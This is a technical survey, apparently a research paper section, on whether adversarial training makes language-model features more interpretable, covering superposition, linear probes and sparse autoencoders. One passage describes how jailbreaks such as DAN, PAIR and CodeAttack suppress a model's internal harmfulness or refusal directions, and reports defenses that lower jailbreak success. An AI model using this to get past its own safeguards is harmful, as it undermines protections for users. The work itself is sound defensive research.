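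### What adversarial training removes

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network to find out which features adversarial training drops. The data had 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. Elimadi trained networks with and without attacks at four levels of feature rarity. The networks trained with attacks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels. At the two levels where features were rarest, the networks trained without attacks dropped none, so a lack of room can't explain the difference.

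This outcome is unsurprising given how large the attacks were relative to the non-robust features. The attacker could use a disturbance 10% as long as the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 in these data. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could erase or fake several of them at once. A robust feature, when present, has a strength between 4.7 and 6. A network therefore gains little from representing the weak features and risks false readings of them. Elimadi also chose the four levels because the effect appears consistently there. When features are present less than about 2% of the time, both kinds of training keep all of the features.

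In this experiment, "robust" means high amplitude, which is unrelated to whether a person could understand the feature. The inputs are random numbers that don't represent anything. If someone had labeled a weak feature "sarcasm" and a strong one "prompt length", training would have dropped sarcasm and kept prompt length. The experiment supports one step of the hypothesis, that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding features, but it does not show whether the remaining features are more concept-like. Elimadi leaves the effect on interpretability in real models to future work.

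A network that stores fewer features may have units that are easier to interpret, but it could lose distinctions that people care about. For example, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests might rely on a faint cue to separate a question about treating a poisoning from one about causing it. If training removed that cue, the model could become simpler and more resistant to perturbation, but worse at telling the two questions apart.

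### Evidence from image networks

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so we can only estimate its superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18 image classifiers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several attack sizes. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed activations better for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since reconstruction is harder when there are more features and they overlap more. They say they could think of no other change that would lower the error.

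Another plausible explanation is that a robust network may respond to less of the detail in each picture, so that fewer features are active at a time. An SAE limited to 8, 16 or 32 active entries would then reconstruct more of the activation, even if the network still stored as many features across all pictures. Gorton and Lewis put the activations on a common scale before training the SAEs, which rules out a difference in overall size but not a difference in how many features are active at a time.

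They also counted the dictionary entries that were active on attacked images. In the last layer they examined, attacks found by projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if the attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A simpler one-step attack barely changed the count at that layer. The increase may also have another cause, because any unusual activation could require more entries to reconstruct, whether or not interference produced it.

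Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in image classifiers more directly, by comparing attacks with the directions a network uses to read each class. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final decision. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the eight classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten, although some attacks still succeeded with ten. Overlap at the final layer therefore explains much of how attacks work when that layer is severely compressed, but little when it has more dimensions. The remaining vulnerability could come from interference in earlier layers or from something else.

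### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should generally reduce it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests this with a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. The method trains an SAE on a layer and adds up how strongly each dictionary entry activates over many inputs. Let pᵢ be entry i's share of the total. The effective number of features is

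$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

H is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when activity is spread more evenly. F is 50 if 50 entries share the activity equally, and 1 if a single entry accounts for all of it. Four entries with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an F of about 2.6. Entries that are rarely or weakly active therefore add little to F. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 entries were active at least occasionally, but F was 5,600. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

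In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed directly from the network's weights. On real networks it depends on the size and training of the SAE, so values are comparable only when the SAE settings are the same. It also doesn't account for the angles between features, so two layers with the same F could have quite different overlaps, and an attacker's leverage depends on those overlaps.

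The experiments covered small fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, trained on three image datasets with attacks of increasing size. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features up to twofold on two-class tasks, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Increasing network capacity had the opposite effect to increasing the number of classes. On handwritten digits, networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calls these two cases the scarcity and abundance regimes, and suggests that networks with spare capacity become more robust by adding features.

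Both effects can occur in the same network. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers gained up to four times their original number. In a version a quarter as wide, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. With three classes, however, mild attacks raised the number of effective features and stronger ones lowered it. Still, the results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that more robustness always means less superposition.

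These findings don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network of similar size has much less spare capacity on it than on CIFAR-10, and the number of features would be expected to fall. The two groups also measured different things. Reconstruction error at a fixed number of active entries can fall while activity spreads over more entries in total.

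It is hard to predict which regime a language model belongs to. Predicting text is much harder than sorting pictures into ten classes, but language models are also far larger than the toy networks. The toy networks were trained against attacks from the start, while jailbreak defenses are usually trained into a finished language model over a comparatively short time. A model whose features are already in superposition may become robust by changing how it responds to a few of them, with little effect on the rest.

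### How mixed are neurons really?

The hypothesis also assumes that superposition makes individual units in ordinary networks hard to interpret. Several studies of language models challenged this assumption in late 2026. They concern MLP neurons, the hidden units in each transformer layer. Each neuron computes a number from the residual stream and adds a vector scaled by that number back to the stream.

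In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls these figures a rough guide because they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have both changed since, so the difference doesn't show that neurons themselves became clearer by that much.

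Cammarata also reports that InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but that with architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. On the superposition account, limited capacity should instead have made neurons combine unrelated concepts.

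*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026; published by Anthropic) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this finding does not show that each neuron has only one meaning.

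A stricter test is whether a description of a neuron predicts the neuron's behavior on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This resembles earlier prediction tests with people on image networks, although random text is an easy comparison and the judge was not a person. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others, but that some were genuinely polysemantic.

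A model's whole computation can be hard to follow even when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read that many neurons for a single token, even if every one had a clear label. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

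If these findings hold up, they mainly weaken the hypothesis's explanation of illegibility. If nine in ten neurons already have one main function, adversarial training has little mixing left to remove, at least at the level of neurons. The explanation of fragility could still hold, because features may be in superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is greater, but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly separated features would have to pass information through the residual stream's limited number of dimensions. Components that never work together could still affect one another there.

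A model of this kind would have mostly readable neurons but still contain many small overlaps in its residual stream that an attacker could exploit. Adversarial training could then reduce interference there without making any neuron more readable. Researchers could test this by auditing the same model's neurons and measuring its residual-stream overlaps before and after adversarial training. If the common-cause hypothesis is right, the neurons should become more readable as the overlaps shrink. If only the overlaps shrink, the training has made the model harder to disturb in a way that has little to do with how readable its neurons are.

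## Linear probes: whether a property can be read off simply

A linear probe tests for one property chosen in advance, whereas auditing neurons or counting features describes a whole layer. Probes take little compute and work on any model whose activations are available, so they are an obvious way to compare an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. But a probe yields several numbers, and adversarial training could improve some of them without making the model's representations more concept-like.

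### The probe and what it measures

For a yes-or-no property, a probe turns an activation h into a probability:

$$p(y=1\,|\,h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe learns only the weights w and the offset b. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits them to labeled sentences by minimizing

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\,|\,h_i)+\alpha\|w\|^2$$

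The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second is a penalty that keeps the weights small.

Accuracy is the share of new examples that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe separates the two classes perfectly, the margin is the smallest distance from any activation h to the probe's boundary, where each distance is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖. Otherwise, the median distance is a convenient substitute. A probe is sparser when fewer of its weights are nonzero. Penalizing the weights' absolute values instead of their squares sets many of them to exactly zero. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on random control labels.

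A probe's sparsity means little on raw activations because it depends on the choice of coordinates. If one layer rotated its activations and the next layer undid the rotation, the model would compute the same thing, but a probe that had needed one weight might now need thousands. Sparsity is more useful when each weight belongs to a labeled feature. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse probes on SAE features to flag harmful prompts about bioweapons. One feature that counted heavily toward "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers then added requests for such formatting to 300 harmful prompts. Both the sparse probe and an ordinary probe on raw activations classified nearly all the altered prompts as harmless. Both had learned a quirk of the training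 data, but it was visible only in the sparse probe's weights.

### Control labels

A probe can score well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters for ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorizing which tag goes with each word.

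A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Their accuracy on the real task was nearly the same, but the second probe could have learned almost any labeling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

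A probe can have low selectivity without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the activations may themselves carry the information needed for the control labels. Those labels depend only on the word, and a probe can identify the word from most activations. If researchers use the same kind of probe on two models, a difference in selectivity therefore partly reflects how easily the probe can identify words from each model's activations.

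A control for probes on whole requests has to base its labels on some surface trait that requests share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. But if every request appears only once, no probe can predict the random label of a new request, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from a chain of reasoning and uses their position in the chain as the shared trait. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' advantage over the second control averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For harmful requests, the shared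 trait could be the topic or the last word.

Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measures how quickly a probe learns. The experimenter trains the probe on a few examples, counts the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels given the probe's predictions, adds that batch to the training set, and repeats. Without a probe, 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode. If the first 50 labels take one bit each and the other 950 average 0.1 bits, the total is 145 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might average 0.4 bits on those 950 labels, for a total of 430, even if it is just as accurate by the end.

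### A wider margin with nothing else changed

Suppose that in some dataset the harmful requests tend to be longer than the harmless ones, and that a probe for harmfulness really reads length. Let w be the probe's direction, a unit vector, and let its boundary pass through zero. Adversarial training at this layer might triple the component of every activation along w and leave the rest alone:

$$h'=h+2(w\cdot h)\,w,\qquad w\cdot h'=3\,(w\cdot h)$$

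Every request stays on the same side of the boundary, so the probe's accuracy doesn't change. For any other probe with weights u, a probe with weights u − ⅔(u·w)w gives every request the same score on the new activations as the original gave on the old ones. The best achievable accuracy on the control labels is therefore the same too. With made-up starting values, the measurements would be as follows.

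| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real labels | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on control labels | 60% | 60% |
| Selectivity | 35 points | 35 points |
| Median distance from the boundary | 2 | 6 |
| Property the probe reads | length | length |

Before training, a disturbance of length 2 could push half the requests across the probe's boundary, but afterward it would take one of length 6. Dividing the disturbance's length by the average length of the activations doesn't remove the effect, because if that average was about 50, stretching one direction in this way barely changes it.

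A wider margin is a sign of resistance, but it doesn't show which property the probe reads. It measures the distance to the probe's boundary, which may differ from the point where the model's behavior changes. A wider margin can also make other measurements look better. If the penalty α stays fixed, a probe on the stretched activations can be equally confident with smaller weights, so it may learn faster and produce a shorter description. A fair comparison requires retuning the penalty for each model or rescaling the activations so that the margins match.

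### Harmfulness or refusal?

A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests is the natural choice for studying jailbreak defenses, but it is hard to interpret. Chat models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, so the probe may detect what the request is about, whether the model is about to refuse, or which words the request contains.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) gives an idea of how much vocabulary and topic can contribute to a probe's performance. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on chat models trained to refuse reached 0.946 to 0.976. Probes on their base models, which had no such training, reached 0.907 to 0.944, and a classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached 0.834 to 0.846. Most of what such a probe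 detects was therefore present before refusal training.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, which removed their refusals, and applied the original probes unchanged. AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but the probes' scores had shifted as a group, so accuracy at the original cutoff was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases. A probe transferred between models can therefore have low accuracy just because its cutoff is wrong for the new model.

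To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and compared their activations with those of ordinary cases at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to refused harmful requests than to accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they were closer to the accepted harmless requests. The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the paper reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

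Zhao and colleagues also asked Llama and Qwen models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction represents harm, because a push toward refusal should have favored "No". The test is less informative about the refusal direction. When they added that direction to harmless requests, the answer stayed "No", which they interpret as an unchanged judgment. But in their example of a harmful request, it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the direction may simply make negative words more likely.

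The harmfulness direction may partly reflect the word at which it is measured. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction, and in 71 of 75 training runs that token's identity explained the readings. The readings probably reflected something else too, since models trained with the same recipe still agreed fairly well after each token's average was subtracted (a correlation of 0.74). Still, a control with one random label per final token seems essential.

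*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two directions at each layer, using 300 harmful and 300 ordinary requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. *HARC* also computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. The separation varies a good deal with the model and the position.

| Model | Position | Cosine between harmfulness and refusal |
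|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Zhao and colleagues) | prompt | about 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | answer, layers 12 and 27 | 0.45 and 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | prompt, most layers | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | answer, layers 12 and 27 | 0.42 and 0.69 |

The low prompt figures for Qwen are uncertain, because Chua and colleagues elsewhere list it among the models whose prompt directions are more entangled.

At layer 27 of Llama, different jailbreaks disturbed different directions. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness reading high and suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. A single harmful-versus-harmless probe would not distinguish these cases.

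Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. At a few chosen layers, the main term of the loss is

$$\max(0,\,m-\cos(h_1,v_{\text{harm}}))+\max(0,\,m-\cos(h_2,v_{\text{ref}}))$$

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the two prompt tokens and m is the required level of similarity. This isn't adversarial training, since nothing searches for a worst-case disturbance, but it widens a margin directly. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. At the trained layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions became more alike.

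People distinguish judging a request harmful from deciding to decline it, so in this respect the representation became less concept-like as the model became more resistant. But the behavior didn't become cruder. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%.

### Results that would favor concepts

Better transfer to new datasets would be the most convincing sign of a concept-like representation. A probe for harmfulness should work on requests from other sources, in other styles and languages, and especially on harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of 39 training checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, warns that scores on familiar data often mislead because a direction can exploit superficial wording. Testing transfer can also reveal differences between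 probes that are harder to see on familiar data. Bricken and colleagues' feature-based probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on bioweapons prompts translated into other languages and encodings, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts.

Researchers can also transfer the probe itself from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this using linear maps between the models' activations, which they fitted on unlabeled text. Transferred sentiment probes averaged 81.7% accuracy when the map was fitted on general questions and 89.6% when it was also fitted on unlabeled reviews, compared with 89.5% for the receiving models' own probes. The method could help show whether adversarial training stretched an existing direction or created a new one. If an ordinary model's probe, transferred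 to its adversarially trained copy, worked as well as the copy's own probe, including on new datasets, the training probably preserved the original property.

Higher selectivity at equal margin would also be evidence of more concept-like representations. Suppose harmfulness probes are 90% accurate on both models after rescaling, but probes for labels tied to the last word are 75% accurate on the ordinary model and 60% on the robust one. Selectivity is then 15 points in the ordinary model and 30 in the robust one, because the last word is harder to read from the robust model while harmfulness is as easy to read as before. This could still be just a loss of detail about words, so transfer matters too.

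If a probe needs fewer dimensions for the same accuracy, the property is at least easier to isolate. Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to ten dimensions, which lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0% and raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 points. But one dimension may be too few for harmfulness. The Olmo study found that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, and people also distinguish between harms such as fraud and violence.

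### Comparisons with adversarially trained models

No published study appears to compare linear probes on a current text-generating model trained with attacks and on a matched model trained without them. The closest is *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021), which fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification datasets, with and without a 20-step attack on the embeddings. The study then trained linear probes on the last layer to recover grammar, which neither version had been fine-tuned to represent. The hardest task was dependency parsing, in which the probe identifies the word that each word depends on. BERT scored 79.29% on this task before any fine-tuning.

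| Fine-tuning dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 74.85% | 76.39% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 72.73% | 74.78% |
| AG News (news topics) | 69.74% | 73.97% |
| MR (film reviews) | 66.59% | 74.19% |

The adversarially trained version also did better on both other grammar tasks for every dataset. But original BERT beat both versions in all the last-layer comparisons, so adversarial training mostly slowed the loss of something BERT already had. Ebrahimi and colleagues share this interpretation. At the eighth layer, however, the adversarially trained DBpedia model reached 86.30%, 1.4 points above original BERT.

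The comparison somewhat favors adversarial training, because Ebrahimi and colleagues tuned the attack's radius on a separate grammar test, while the ordinary models had no such setting to tune. They trained each model only once and did not report selectivity or margins. They varied the complexity of nonlinear parsing probes, and the adversarially trained models did better at every level. This result fits the fewer-dimensions criterion for grammar, but the representations as a whole were not simpler. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the researchers replaced a layer's activations for a sentence with a rank-one or rank-two approximation.

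Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat with versions fine-tuned using attacks on the embeddings or on layer 4. They plotted activations for harmful and harmless requests along the two directions of greatest variation. The two groups appeared less separate after latent adversarial training, although the differences between paired requests were concentrated in fewer dimensions. They didn't train a probe, which might still have separated the groups along a direction the plots left out. Their baseline was the original chat model with no further fine-tuning, so some of the change may have come from the extra training rather than the attacks.

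*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) trains probes with hidden layers, rather than linear ones, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations of harmful content without searching for worst-case perturbations. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with 99.7% accuracy on the original model and 99.9% on the hardened one. Because the original score was already so close to 100%, the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

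## What sparse autoencoders measure, and how far to trust them

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so if adversarial training gives a model cleaner features, an SAE might reveal this even for features nobody was looking for. But "clean" can mean several things, and some of the easiest to measure have little to do with whether a person can understand the features.

### Training an SAE

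An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Each entry of z has its own column in W_d, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a fixed offset b_d. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In these SAEs, z had 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 dimensions, but only 80 to 320 entries were active at a time, depending on the setting.

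Training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, and it pushes most entries to zero. Training could reduce this penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of W_d to compensate, so the standard recipe fixes every column's length at 1. Many newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries directly. A training step for TopK, one of these designs, goes as follows.

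1. Run text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Encode each activation, keep its k largest entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Decode what is left.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights so that the reconstruction error falls.

### What "clean features" can mean

At least five different findings could lead someone to call a model's features clean.

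| Finding | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error with a fixed number of active entries | The activations are compressible |
| Few active entries at a fixed reconstruction error | The activations are compressible |
| SAEs with different random starting weights learn the same features | The activations largely determine the dictionary |
| A written label predicts when a feature is active | People can name the feature |
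| Removing a feature has the effect that its label implies | The model uses the feature as its name suggests |

Only the last two bear directly on whether a representation is concept-like. Compressibility is a kind of simplicity, and a simple representation need not mean anything to a person. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited entries could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry. Such an SAE would be a lookup table with a separate entry for each activation.

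Sparsity can make labels less accurate. Suppose an SAE has an entry for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Activating both on "snake" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so training may make the general entry inactive for that word. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. The general entry might be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on the rest for no obvious reason.

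### Why good reconstruction is ambiguous

Activations are easier to rebuild if they vary less, or if most of their variation lies in a few directions, whatever those directions mean. Suppose a model's activations vary independently along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 along each. A crude SAE uses its ten active entries to rebuild ten fixed directions exactly and ignores the other 90, so its average squared error is 90. It needs a pair of entries for each direction it rebuilds, one for positive values and one for negative values.

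Now halve every activation and have the next layer double it again. The model computes the same thing, but the error falls to 22.5. The usual correction is to divide by the total variance, which gives the fraction of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}$$

This fraction is 10% both before and after the halving. However, it does not correct for variation concentrated in a few directions. If ten directions have a variance of 9.1 each and the other 90 have 0.1 each, the same crude SAE explains 91%.

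| Activations | Total variance | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in 100 directions | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| The same, halved | 25 | 22.5 | 10% |
| Most variance in ten directions | 100 | 9 | 91% |

Adversarial training could plausibly concentrate variation like this, because it trains a model to ignore directions that an attacker can use. Gorton and Lewis used a common scale for the robust ResNet18 classifiers, which corrected for size but not for concentration. A stricter comparison would also report how much variance the best k fixed directions explain, and count only the variance that the SAE explains beyond that.

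Another common score, loss recovered, depends on the model's predictions. It compares the model's loss L when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions with its normal loss and with its loss when zeros replace the activations:

$$\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{normal}}-L_{\text{zero}}}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.35 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and 10 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss increase caused by the zeros. If a second model has the same first two losses but a loss of 17 with zeros, the same increase of 0.35 counts as 97.5% recovery. The second model seems easier to reconstruct only because it depends more on that layer.

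An SAE can get a good score, even a properly corrected one, without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, because missing a rare one adds little to the average error. An SAE with an excellent score could therefore lack a feature for a rare kind of dangerous request.

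### Labels and what they predict

Large SAEs have too many entries for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave 40 examples of an entry's activity to Llama 3.1 70B and asked for a short description. The model then received the description and 200 passages and had to identify which passages activated the entry. Half did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Researchers could test labels written by people in the same way.

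The inactive passages are often random text, which lets vague labels score well. One of Paulo and Belrose's entries responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The label "legal citations" might have scored nearly as well, because few random passages contain legal citations. To distinguish the two labels, the test would need to include near misses, such as legal citations with no country name.

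A high score doesn't show that the language model has learned anything, either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores dropped to near chance only when each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

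The likely reason is that even a random network carries information about which word it has received. An SAE can learn an entry for the word "goat", and the label "the word goat" will be accurate but trivial. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random models most entries responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. If adversarial training tied a model's features more closely to single words, its label scores could rise while its features became less abstract, so a comparison should report both label scores and token spread.

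Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a single entry identifies a chosen concept (0.69 against 0.72).

This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction at the 0.8 limit can still have a learned component of length 0.6. When the decoder directions were completely frozen, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, although in another the concept-identification score still matched the trained SAE's at one setting (0.70). Training the directions clearly helps, but a good score on a standard test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

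### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired their features one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

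By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's entries had no counterpart in any of the others. Older designs that use the λ penalty were more stable than TopK.

Some unshared features are readable. The Supreme Court entry is an example, as its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better labels on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good labels. Each training run probably finds only some of the readable features.

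More training data helps, but reconstruction is a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million activations. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations came close to the 500-million SAE's reconstruction, but only 2% of the features strictly matched, rising to 29% with 50 million activations. The paper also cites Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that are themselves reproducible. Different runs may therefore divide the same subspace differently.

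If an SAE trained on an ordinary model shares only 30% of its features with one trained on an adversarially trained model, the adversarial training may have changed nothing, because different seeds alone might produce that much difference. The baseline should be the overlap between two SAEs trained on the ordinary model with different seeds.

### Noisy benchmarks

SAEBench applies eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction than several other designs but did best on five of the eight evaluations at typical sparsity levels.

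Three of the evaluations concern what happens when researchers remove or change features:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to judge people's professions partly by gender. It removes the SAE entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the entries associated with one class, such as one profession, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.
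- **RAVEL** copies some entries from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". Ideally the language model then places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French".

The two removal tests apply classifiers to the SAE's output and never run the language model on the changed activations. They show whether the SAE has separated two concepts, but only RAVEL shows whether the model uses the entries as expected.

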